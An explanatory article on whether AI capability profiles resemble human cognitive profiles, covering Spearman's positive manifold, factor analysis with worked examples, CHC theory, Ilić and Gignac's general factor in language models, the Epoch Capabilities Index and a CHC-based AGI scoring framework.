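# Do AI capability profiles look like human cognitive profiles?

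## What a cognitive profile is and how factor analysis finds structure in test scores

A cognitive profile is the pattern of a person's strengths and weaknesses across different kinds of mental task. Someone might have a large vocabulary, average arithmetic skills and a poor memory for lists. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also do better at some tasks than at others, and the term "capability profile" covers both people and AI systems. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out how human profiles are organised. Whether AI profiles are organised the same way is an open question.

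The question matters because mental testing uses a small set of tasks to predict performance on many others. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that children's intelligence test scores at about age 11 correlate with their results in national school examinations at 16, by as much as 0.8 in some studies, although the tests contain no chemistry questions or history essays. It also lists such tests among the best and cheapest predictors of job performance. The tests can be very short. In *Pathfinder*, a project to build the briefest valid measure of general ability, researchers started with 18 tests containing 293 questions in total and used statistics to select the few that best represented the rest.

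All of this works only because people's abilities are correlated. Someone who is good at abstract puzzles usually knows more words than average too, so a tester can measure one ability and make a fair guess at the other. If the two were unrelated, a puzzle score would measure only puzzle ability. The puzzle score is a proxy, an easily measured quantity used to estimate one that is harder to measure, and it is only as reliable as the correlation between them. Much evidence supports this correlation in people, but researchers have to test for it separately in AI systems.

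### The positive manifold

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At +1 the scores lie on a rising straight line, at 0 they have no linear relation, and at −1 they lie on a falling straight line, so high scores on one test go with low scores on the other.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, used correlations to compare schoolwork with simple tests of the senses. At a preparatory school, he took the boys' rankings in classics, French, English and mathematics and adjusted them for age. He also measured the smallest difference in pitch each boy could hear and obtained a ranking of their musical talent. All fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive. They averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.40, between pitch discrimination and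 music, to 0.83, between classics and French.

Psychologists now use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across test-takers. Spearman also noticed that classics had the highest correlation with every other measure in his table, French usually came next, and the order hardly changed from column to column. He inferred that the different branches of study were "all variously saturated with some common fundamental Function". If every score depends partly on a common ability and partly on something specific to the test, a subject that depends heavily on the common ability should correlate well with all the others, as classics did. Spearman also thought that a few minutes of comparing tones on a monochord, a one-stringed instrument, was almost as good a guide to a child's general intelligence as the child's rank in the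 arithmetic class.

The signs of Spearman's correlations are more trustworthy than their sizes. Only 33 boys at the school had complete results, and the pitch figures in his table came from the 22 who took music lessons. He also corrected many of his results for measurement error, but the correction was rough. For one village school, it gave a correlation of 1.01 between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. He averaged this with other estimates and reported 1.00.

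Spearman also tested the pitch discrimination of a further 36 village children, and for the older ones he had their teachers' ratings of brightness. Among these older children the two measures had a correlation of −0.25, meaning that those with better pitch discrimination tended to be rated less bright. But age had opposite relations to the two measures, and once Spearman had allowed for age and for measurement error, the correlation became +0.41. He put little weight on this number, since the sample was small and the ratings crude. But he concluded that in a mixed group, an irrelevant difference among the test-takers can reverse a conclusion, and that testing more children of the same mixture would not have helped.

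Studies have consistently found the positive manifold. The American psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century, including work by researchers who had denied finding any general factor. According to Deary and colleagues, the tests correlated positively in every study. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

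The general factor, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for the largest share of what different tests have in common. Its size is usually given as the percentage of variance (the spread of scores around their average) that it explains. Carroll's studies put this at around 40% and sometimes more, while Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50%. When a large sample takes two different and varied batteries of tests, the general factors from the two correlate highly, so *g* does not depend heavily on the choice of tests.

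### Broad and narrow abilities

Even a general factor that explains 50% of the variation in scores leaves half unexplained. Some of that half is measurement error, and some is specific to individual tests. The rest is shared by tests with similar content, which correlate more strongly with one another than with other kinds of tests. For example, a person who is good at one memory test tends to do better on other memory tests than their general ability would predict.

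Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is the standard model of this structure. Carroll proposed three levels in 1993, with general ability at the top. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had a rival scheme of broad abilities and rejected a single factor above them. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, recounts that the psychologist Kevin McGrew combined the two schemes in 1997. The combined version keeps general ability at the top. The second level has 16 or 17 broad abilities, depending on the edition, although *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* treats about eight as the usual set. The lowest level has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as deduction or knowledge of word meanings. The table gives the broad abilities that come up most often in comparisons with AI.

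| Broad ability | What it covers | A typical human test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving unfamiliar problems | Finding the missing piece of an abstract pattern |
| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Using knowledge and skills learned through education and culture | Vocabulary |
| Working memory (Gwm) | Holding information in mind while doing something with it | Repeating a list of digits backwards |
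| Visual processing (Gv) | Perceiving and mentally manipulating shapes | Deciding whether two drawings show the same object rotated |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing simple, practised operations quickly | Matching symbols to numbers against the clock |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Knowing mathematical symbols, operations and procedures | Arithmetic |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Understanding and producing written text | Reading comprehension |

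Comprehension-knowledge is close to what Cattell called crystallised ability, which psychologists often contrast with fluid ability. People who score high on one tend to score high on the other, but the two change differently with age. Average scores on vocabulary and general knowledge stay fairly steady from young adulthood into old age, while those on abstract reasoning and other tests of active mental work fall. CHC theory classifies abilities and does not explain this difference. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, which uses the theory to sort a large collection of tests, states that the theory does not explain how skills develop.

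Working memory, which many comparisons between people and AI systems rely on, is the limited capacity to hold information in mind and manipulate it at the same time. Repeating a string of digits in the order heard mainly requires storage, and psychologists treat it as a test of short-term memory. Repeating the string backwards also requires manipulation, because the person has to remember the digits while reversing them.

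The context window is the AI quantity that people most often compare with working memory. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once, and in some current models it is a million. Ilić and Gignac suggest that it might serve as a rough proxy for short-term memory capacity. But the context window measures only how much text fits, while working memory also includes what a person can do with the information they hold in mind.

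### Four tests that all correlate at 0.5

Factor analysis, in the loose sense, is a family of methods for finding a few dimensions that could account for a table of correlations. As a small example, suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, which is about typical for humans.

The analyst first standardises the scores on each test by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Each test then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the four tests have a total variance of 4. Next, the analyst puts the correlations in a four-by-four table, with 1s on the diagonal, because each test correlates perfectly with itself, and 0.5 everywhere else.

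Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the four tests that captures the most variance. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1; otherwise one could get any variance at all by using bigger weights.) In this example the tests are interchangeable, so equal weights are best. To see how much variance they capture, multiply the table by a column of four 1s. Every row gives the same answer:

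1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

The result is the same column with each entry 2.5 times as large. A column that a table only rescales in this way is an eigenvector of the table, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. For a table of correlations, the eigenvalue is also the variance of the corresponding weighted sum. So the first principal component accounts for 2.5 of the total variance of 4, or 62.5%.

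A contrast between the first two tests has weights 1, −1, 0 and 0. The first row gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the second gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the other two give 0. Each weight is halved, so the eigenvalue is 0.5. Four tests allow three independent contrasts, each with an eigenvalue of 0.5. The four eigenvalues add up to the total, 2.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.

A person's position on the first component depends on the sum of the four scores, which is the overall height of the profile. The contrasts describe its shape, such as whether the person does better on test A than on test B. Even with a first component this large, 37.5% of the variance is in the shapes, so a strong general factor still leaves plenty of room for people to be good at some things and bad at others.

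A loading measures how strongly a test depends on a factor. For standardised scores and a single dimension, it is the correlation between the test and the factor. Each test here has a loading of 0.79 on the first component, and squaring that loading gives 0.625, the same 62.5%.

Krakauer (2026) applies this analysis to language models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and adds a measure called effective dimensionality, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. For the four tests, it is 16 divided by 7, or about 2.3. It would be 1 if one dimension explained all the variation in scores, and 4 if the tests were unrelated.

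Principal components differ from factors, though many papers use the words interchangeably. Principal components summarize all the variance in the scores, including measurement error and whatever is specific to one test. Factor analysis models each score as the sum of a common part and a part specific to that test, and the factors are meant to account only for the common part. If a single factor is responsible for all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. If every correlation is 0.5 and all loadings are equal, each loading is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, and the factor accounts for 50% of the variance. The first principal component of the same correlations accounts for 62.5%. Both figures are correct, and the component's is higher because it includes some variance that the tests don't share.

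The gap between the first principal component's share of the variance and the general factor's share depends on the number of tests. With k tests that all correlate at r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k of the variance. For twelve tests correlating at 0.5, that is about 54%, close to the factor model's 50%. With only four tests, each principal component accounts for 25% even if the tests are uncorrelated. A short battery therefore inflates the first component's percentage, and percentages from batteries of different lengths are not directly comparable. This may partly explain why Krakauer's range for the first component in people, 40 to 60%, is a little higher than the 40 to 50% usually attributed to the general factor.

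Real data look much like the invented case. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) analysed four tests from a large British health study with participants aged 44 to 81. One was a pattern-completion puzzle, one had people match symbols to numbers at speed, and one mixed verbal and numerical reasoning questions. In the fourth, the trail-making test, people touched numbers and letters alternately (1, A, 2, B and so on) as fast as they could. Psychologists often use this test to measure executive control, the ability to direct attention, suppress automatic responses and switch rules when circumstances change.

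The correlations among the four tests ranged in size from 0.30 to 0.41, somewhat below the textbook figure. The first principal component accounted for 55% of the variance. In a factor model that also allowed for extra overlap between the two reasoning tests, the general factor accounted for 40%. That share fell to 32% when Cox and colleagues corrected the scores for age and sex. Older participants in a sample like this tend to do worse on every test, and that alone makes the tests correlate. Anything that raises or lowers all of a test-taker's scores together enlarges the general factor, even if it has little to do with intelligence in the ordinary sense.

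### A factor describes differences within a population

Factor analysis depends entirely on differences between test-takers. If they all had identical scores, there would be no variance, no correlations and no factor to find, even if they all reasoned perfectly well. A general factor describes the scores of a group, so one person doesn't have a factor structure, only a position on the factor relative to other people. That position indicates only a tendency in how well they do on any particular ability. For example, Spearman pointed out that the best musician in his school was far from the top intellectually.

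A factor therefore does not describe how any one mind works. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that would cause it. The evidence for the regularity is overwhelming, but its cause is unknown. Some theories explain the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among tests, without a single underlying capacity.

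Factor analysis has also been applied to groups. In 2010 Anita Woolley and her colleagues gave batteries of tasks to small teams, treated each team as one test-taker, and reported a general factor of "collective intelligence". In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed the work that followed and found that independent attempts to reproduce this factor had partly or completely failed, so its existence is in doubt. Factor analysis can be run on any table of scores, whether the rows are people, committees or computer programs, so finding a factor is no evidence that the rows have anything like a brain in common.

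According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, the factor a researcher extracts can depend on the tasks, the sample size and how similar the sample's members are. Samples of AI systems are unusual because, as Krakauer notes, developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, whereas psychologists draw their subjects from a natural population.

A general factor also does not depend on how high the scores are. Standardising subtracts each test's average before the analysis begins, so adding 30 points to everyone's vocabulary score would not change any correlation. Something similar happened during the twentieth century, when average scores on intelligence tests rose over several decades. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. Flynn was clear that it did not affect the tests' reliability or validity within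 each generation.

The word "general" causes some confusion here. In computer science, artificial general intelligence usually means a level of performance, roughly that of a human. Ilić and Gignac describe an earlier proposal by Gignac and a colleague to use the term for the pattern of positive correlations instead. In that sense, a group of weak AI systems could have as strong a general factor as a group of highly capable ones, so finding the factor would not show how close any of them came to human ability.

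### Two groups with opposite profiles

A second example, with invented numbers, shows how two groups can have the same correlation between two tests but very different scores. Three people and three AI systems each take a puzzle test and a knowledge test, both marked out of 100.

| Test-taker | Puzzle score | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 85 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 90 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 95 | 30 |
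| AI system 1 | 20 | 80 |
| AI system 2 | 30 | 88 |
| AI system 3 | 40 | 96 |

Among both the people and the AI systems, those that do better on puzzles also do better on knowledge, and each group's points lie on a straight line, so the correlation within each group is +1. Analysing either group separately would show a perfect positive manifold, with one dimension accounting for all of the variance. Yet every person is far better at puzzles than at knowledge, and every AI system is the reverse. These opposite profiles are not visible in the correlations because standardising the scores removes the group averages.

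Pooling the six test-takers does not solve the problem. The correlation across the whole table is about −0.93, because one group has the high puzzle scores and the other has the high knowledge scores. Group differences affect the correlation here as age differences did among Spearman's village children, but more strongly. The first principal component of the pooled table accounts for 96% of the variance, but the two tests load on it with opposite signs. It therefore separates the people from the AI systems and does not reflect being good at both tests. A researcher has to check the loadings before calling any large component general.

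The example also shows how a proxy can fail. For the three people, the knowledge score is always the puzzle score minus 65. Applying that rule to the AI system that scored 30 on puzzles predicts a knowledge score of −35, below the test's minimum of 0. The system actually scored 88. Puzzle scores do predict knowledge scores perfectly among the AI systems, but through a different linear relationship that nobody could have worked out from the human scores. Even comparing raw scores assumes that a 90 on the puzzle test reflects the same ability in a person as in an AI system. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and a correlation within either group cannot establish it.

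## The view that AI systems have a general factor of their own

In that invented example, the people and the AI systems had opposite profiles, yet within each group a single number ranked its members correctly on both tests. One view of AI capability profiles concerns only how AI models rank against each other. It holds that they differ mainly along one dimension, so a model that beats others at mathematics will usually beat them at coding and reading comprehension too.

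People who hold this view claim that one number can replace a long list of scores with little loss and can predict scores nobody has measured yet. Both would be useful because AI models are tested very unevenly. Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark often becomes too easy within a few years, so an old model and a new one may have no benchmarks in common. Ilić and Gignac add a statistical reason to look for a general factor, since finding one would justify giving each model a single overall score.

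Neither claim requires the factor to be human *g*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares its index to an IQ test because both are meant to measure a broad capability that helps with many tasks. But the index contains no human scores, so it cannot show whether this capability has the same cause in AI systems and people. Ilić and Gignac go a little further and suggest that language models, like people, may have some common efficiency in processing information that underlies their scores.

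Early studies disagreed about the number of dimensions. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models and found three factors, which it identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed that a handful of principal components explains much of the variation in benchmark scores. According to the summary in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), these components also rise by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, but only within certain families of related models.

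### Twelve tests and 591 language models

Ilić and Gignac collected their data in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and benchmark results. The site listed 3,862 models, but many were close copies, because anyone can download a published model, adjust it slightly and upload the result under a new name. Critics could say that counting the copies separately inflates the correlations.

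The two researchers therefore thinned the sample in stages. A clustering program that looks for near-duplicates reduced it to 2,680 models. Three months later, 264 of these had disappeared from the site, and two others had the same name apart from capital letters, which left 2,415. The researchers then counted two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and their names were within about 20 single-character edits of each other. This left 591 models. A name is a crude guide to what a model is like, but the results were much the same for the 591, the 2,415 and a third sample of 1,599 that they chose by judgement.

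Each model had a percentage score on 12 tests, which Ilić and Gignac grouped under four abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge of fields such as law or medicine. Three tests were separate benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems, and in WinoGrande the model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. The other nine tests came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

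All 66 correlations among the tests were positive. They ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaged 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people.

However, the data did not fit the structure Ilić and Gignac had predicted, which was four broad abilities with a general factor above them, as in CHC theory. Fitting that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. A single factor fitted badly, and two factors fitted only slightly better. The two-factor solution also looked unstable, but its factors correlated at 0.78, which suggested that something general lay behind both.

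The version Ilić and Gignac accepted has a general factor that affects all 12 tests and a weaker one that affects only the knowledge and reading tests. It also allows for extra overlap within three pairs of similar tests. Loadings on the general factor averaged 0.81, and the highest, 0.96, was for a mix of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions. They calculated that the general factor explains 65.6% of the variance, by dividing the sum of the squared loadings, 7.87, by the number of tests. The figure for people is 40 to 50%.

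They also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94, which is the share of the variance in models' *total* scores that comes from the general factor. It is higher than 65.6% because adding the scores together partly cancels out the peculiarities of individual tests, while the common part accumulates. Human test batteries usually reach the mid to high 0.80s.

Ilić and Gignac chose this structure after the one they had planned failed on the same data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. It also missed one of the standards of fit they had set, though they considered that standard too strict for this kind of data. But the correlations between tests do not depend on which structure fits or how well. For 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.73, the formula from the four-test example gives a first principal component of at least (1 + 11 × 0.73) / 12,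 or 75% of the variance, compared with 54% for twelve typical human tests.

### Why the correlations are higher than in people

Part of the explanation is that AI test scores contain less random error, which weakens correlations. The 12 tests had a median of 300 questions, and no person could answer that many on test after test without getting tired or distracted. Ilić and Gignac put the median reliability of their tests at 0.97, where 1 means no random error. For the subtests of a leading adult intelligence test, they put it at perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Dividing the correlations by these reliabilities gives a rough correction for error. It raises a typical human correlation from 0.5 to between 0.63 and 0.67, and the AI correlation from 0.73 to 0.75, so random error probably accounts for much of the gap but not all.

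The tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery. None measured spatial ability, memory span or processing speed. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the general factor, but note that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, a widely used set of intelligence tests, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. That comparison doesn't rule out inflation, because nine of the 12 AI tests came from one exam with one question format, and a model that handles the format badly will lose marks on all nine.

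Some of the individual correlations are odd. HellaSwag, which Ilić and Gignac classed as fluid reasoning, correlated 0.95 with WinoGrande, a reading test, but only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two fluid reasoning tests, which were both mathematical. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two tests made from the same set of elementary mathematics questions. This is probably because both tests were too hard for these models. The average scores were 33% and 31%, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so many of the differences between models must have been luck. A low correlation can therefore mean that a test was too hard for the sample rather than that it measures a separate ability.

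Ilić and Gignac then compared the general factor with model size and found a correlation of 0.54 with parameter count across 577 models. Scores rose steeply from 100 million parameters to about 10 billion, levelled off until about 20 billion and then climbed slowly up to 80 billion. There were too few models above that size to identify a trend. Size alone explains about 29% of the variation in scores (0.54 squared), and Ilić and Gignac expect training data, architecture and other design choices to account for much of the rest.

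They called their factor "artificial general ability" and not artificial general intelligence, even in Gignac's sense of a pattern of positive correlations. They argued that a factor called artificial general intelligence should appear across both verbal and spatial tests, and they had no spatial ones. They were also unsure whether the scores reflected intelligence or learned achievement.

### More recent samples

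The models in that study are now old, and most were small, with a median of about 7 billion parameters. But newer work with other models and benchmarks also finds a strong common dimension. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one general factor, though they do not think it covers everything. They built more tests from three that psychologists use on people, and found that these correlate with the standard benchmarks but also measure abilities the benchmarks miss.

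Epoch AI has examined the correlations directly, using 17 benchmarks (15 according to its description of the analysis) chosen so that any two had at least five models in common. It used rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models on each benchmark. This suits benchmarks because scores bunch together near 0% and 100%, so two benchmarks can rank the models identically even though the relationship between their scores isn't linear.

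The median rank correlation was 0.73. It matches Ilić and Gignac's average by coincidence, since the two figures are different statistics from different data. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so a benchmark predicts results in its own category only slightly better than results in other categories.

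Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models, so individual values are uncertain. Epoch also warns that benchmarks will tend to correlate when the models tested span a long range of release dates, because newer models are better at almost everything.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If one dimension really does account for most of the differences, it should be possible to place every model on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to do this. Ho and colleagues, a group from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method, which resembles one that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

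score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where e is the constant 2.718. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is 0 and the predicted score is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. As capability rises above difficulty the score climbs towards 100%, quickly at first and then more slowly, and as it drops below difficulty the score falls towards 0%. Plotted on a graph, this is an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve.

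Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so the method estimates them from the scores of models tested on more than one benchmark, as a small invented example shows.

| AI model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 27% |
| Y | 73% | 50% |
| Z | not tested | 73% |

The scale needs a starting point, so we set benchmark A's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Model X scored 50% on A, so its capability is 0. Model Y scored 73%, which the formula gives for a capability of 1. Y scored 50% on benchmark B, so B's difficulty must be 1. X's capability is one unit below B's difficulty, and X scored 27% on B, which the formula gives if B's slope is 1.

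The scores of the two models that took both benchmarks determine B's difficulty and slope. Model Z took only B and scored 73%, which places it one unit above B's difficulty, at a capability of 2. Its predicted score on benchmark A is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88%.

Real scores contain errors and don't fit together so neatly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because these would have overlapped too little with the others. A complete table would have 6,802 entries, so about four-fifths were missing. A program gave every model and benchmark the same starting values, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

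Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They needed to fix these values because the predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by the same amount, or if every capability and difficulty doubled and the slopes halved. On their scale, the original GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted WinoGrande score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%.

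### A prediction on the current scale

The published index uses the same equation with a different fitting method and different units. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. Epoch sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. These two values are arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

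The documentation lists ARC-AGI and WeirdML with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A model would have to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore good for separating models of similar capability near that difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

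Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1*, a results page for an OpenAI model released in November 2025, gives that model an ECI of 151. Its predicted ARC-AGI score takes three steps:

1. Capability minus difficulty is 151 − 145.4 = 5.6.
2. Multiplying by the slope gives 0.21 × 5.6 = 1.18.
3. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.18)), or 76%.

The actual score was 73%. That result was probably among the data used to calculate the model's ECI, so the comparison is more a check on the fit than a true forecast.

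A model with a single underlying capability can still score very differently on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini on its medium setting has a score of 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It scored 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition but 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Under the index, a gap like this reflects the difficulty of the benchmarks rather than a weakness in the model.

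When GPT-5.1 came out, it ranked first among the models Epoch was tracking. It has since dropped to 70th of 247, and the highest ECI on the list is 173. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The rate was 6 points a year for models without this feature. Small differences between models are less certain. For example, the 90% intervals overlap for OpenAI's o3, with an estimated ECI of 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5), and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3).

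### How well one number predicts

The ECI assumes a single dimension, so it would produce one number for each model whether or not one number is enough. We can judge whether it is enough by how closely the ECI's predictions match the actual scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that AI capabilities cannot really be reduced to a single number, and say they chose the simplest version to see how well it would work.

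They measured this with R², the share of the variation in actual scores that the predictions account for. It averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. When they left out random sets of benchmarks, the estimated speed of progress hardly changed. The median over 100 attempts was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

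A harder test is to predict something that is not in the index. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks can get, in the time people take to do them, before a model's success rate falls below a chosen level. It calls this the model's time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula linking capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with known horizons, and tested it on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85.

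Most single benchmarks did worse than the index. Only 18 of the 38 had enough data for the comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. Six benchmarks beat the index, but each was compared using at most 13 models, about half as many as were used for the index. The result is good evidence that combining benchmarks helps. It is weaker evidence for a general ability, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and newer models tend to have both higher capability scores and longer horizons.

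The errors also follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things, and a separate Epoch analysis found a second, smaller dimension with a similar pattern.

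Epoch AI partly accounts for this by also publishing indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 might have a mathematics ECI of 160, which means it does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch also acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

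### Why one study finds one factor and another finds three

The same correlations can support both Burnell and colleagues' three factors and the single factor in the later studies, even though the two results seem to contradict each other. For example, in a set of six benchmarks, two each for mathematics, coding and reasoning, benchmarks of the same kind might correlate at 0.8 and those of different kinds at 0.7. These values are close to what Epoch AI found.

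Each row of the correlation table adds up to 1 + 0.8 + 4 × 0.7 = 4.6, so the first principal component accounts for 4.6 of the total variance of 6, or 77%. The next largest component accounts for 0.4, which is less than the variance of a single benchmark (1), so an analyst looking for a compact summary would keep only the first component.

A single factor cannot reproduce the correlations exactly. Because the benchmarks all have the same pattern of correlations, it would give them equal loadings and predict the same correlation for every pair, but the table contains both 0.7 and 0.8. Three factors, one for each kind of benchmark, do reproduce the table, with loadings of 0.89 and a correlation of 0.875 between any two factors. Since these factors are so highly correlated, a higher-order general factor could explain their correlations, as in CHC theory. Finding three factors contradicts a general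 factor only if the three are nearly unrelated.

The number of factors found also depends on the method used to choose it. Ilić and Gignac used parallel analysis, a common procedure that compares the real data with random numbers, and it indicated one factor. They note that this procedure gets the number wrong about a quarter of the time, and the structure they finally accepted had a second, smaller factor.

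An analysis also can't find a factor for an ability that its tests barely measure. Ilić and Gignac used three fluid reasoning tests, two of them about mathematics, and concluded that better tests were needed to find out whether fluid reasoning forms a separate factor in language models. Adding several tests that use images, or that require a model to keep track of changing information, could reveal factors that their 12 tests could not detect.

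A sample that includes both very weak and very strong models will show high correlations between almost any two benchmarks, whereas specialities are easier to see among models of similar strength. Small samples also give less precise correlations. With 29 models, the typical sampling error of a correlation near 0.7 is about 0.1, as large as the gap between same-kind and different-kind benchmarks in the example, so a cluster of tests could appear or disappear by chance. With 591 models, the error is about 0.02. That figure assumes the models are independent, but many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of others, so the real error is probably larger.

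## The view that human ability lists can measure AI

Even a strong general factor in AI scores does not show how any model compares with a person or which abilities all the models lack. One proposal for finding out is to test AI systems on the list of abilities that psychologists drew up for people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that a list of human abilities is a sensible guide to what a general AI system would need, because people are the only known example of general intelligence. CHC theory provides the best-tested list. It rests on about a century of factor analysis, and almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-to-one now follow it, openly or not. It also comes with many tests designed to isolate one ability at a time, whereas on an ordinary task a system can use a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another.

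The group includes Kevin McGrew, who combined the two older schemes into CHC theory. The group defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. The definition covers only mental abilities, so it leaves out motor skills and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer it as a forecast of which jobs AI could do.

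Using the human list this way doesn't require AI scores to correlate as human scores do. In people, fluid reasoning tests strongly predict performance on other mental tests, which is why short tests can work. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this prediction may not hold for AI systems, so although they take their headings from CHC theory, they test every area directly and give reasoning no more weight than any other area.

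### Ten areas worth ten points each

The framework has ten areas, each worth 10% of a total "AGI score". The scores below are points out of ten.

| Area | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top marks in school-leaving exams in science and history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Word problems, competition algebra, calculus | 4 | 10 |
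| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind an abstract pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a short list, answering questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
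| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not process images or sound. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 did not improve in speed or in either kind of long-term memory.

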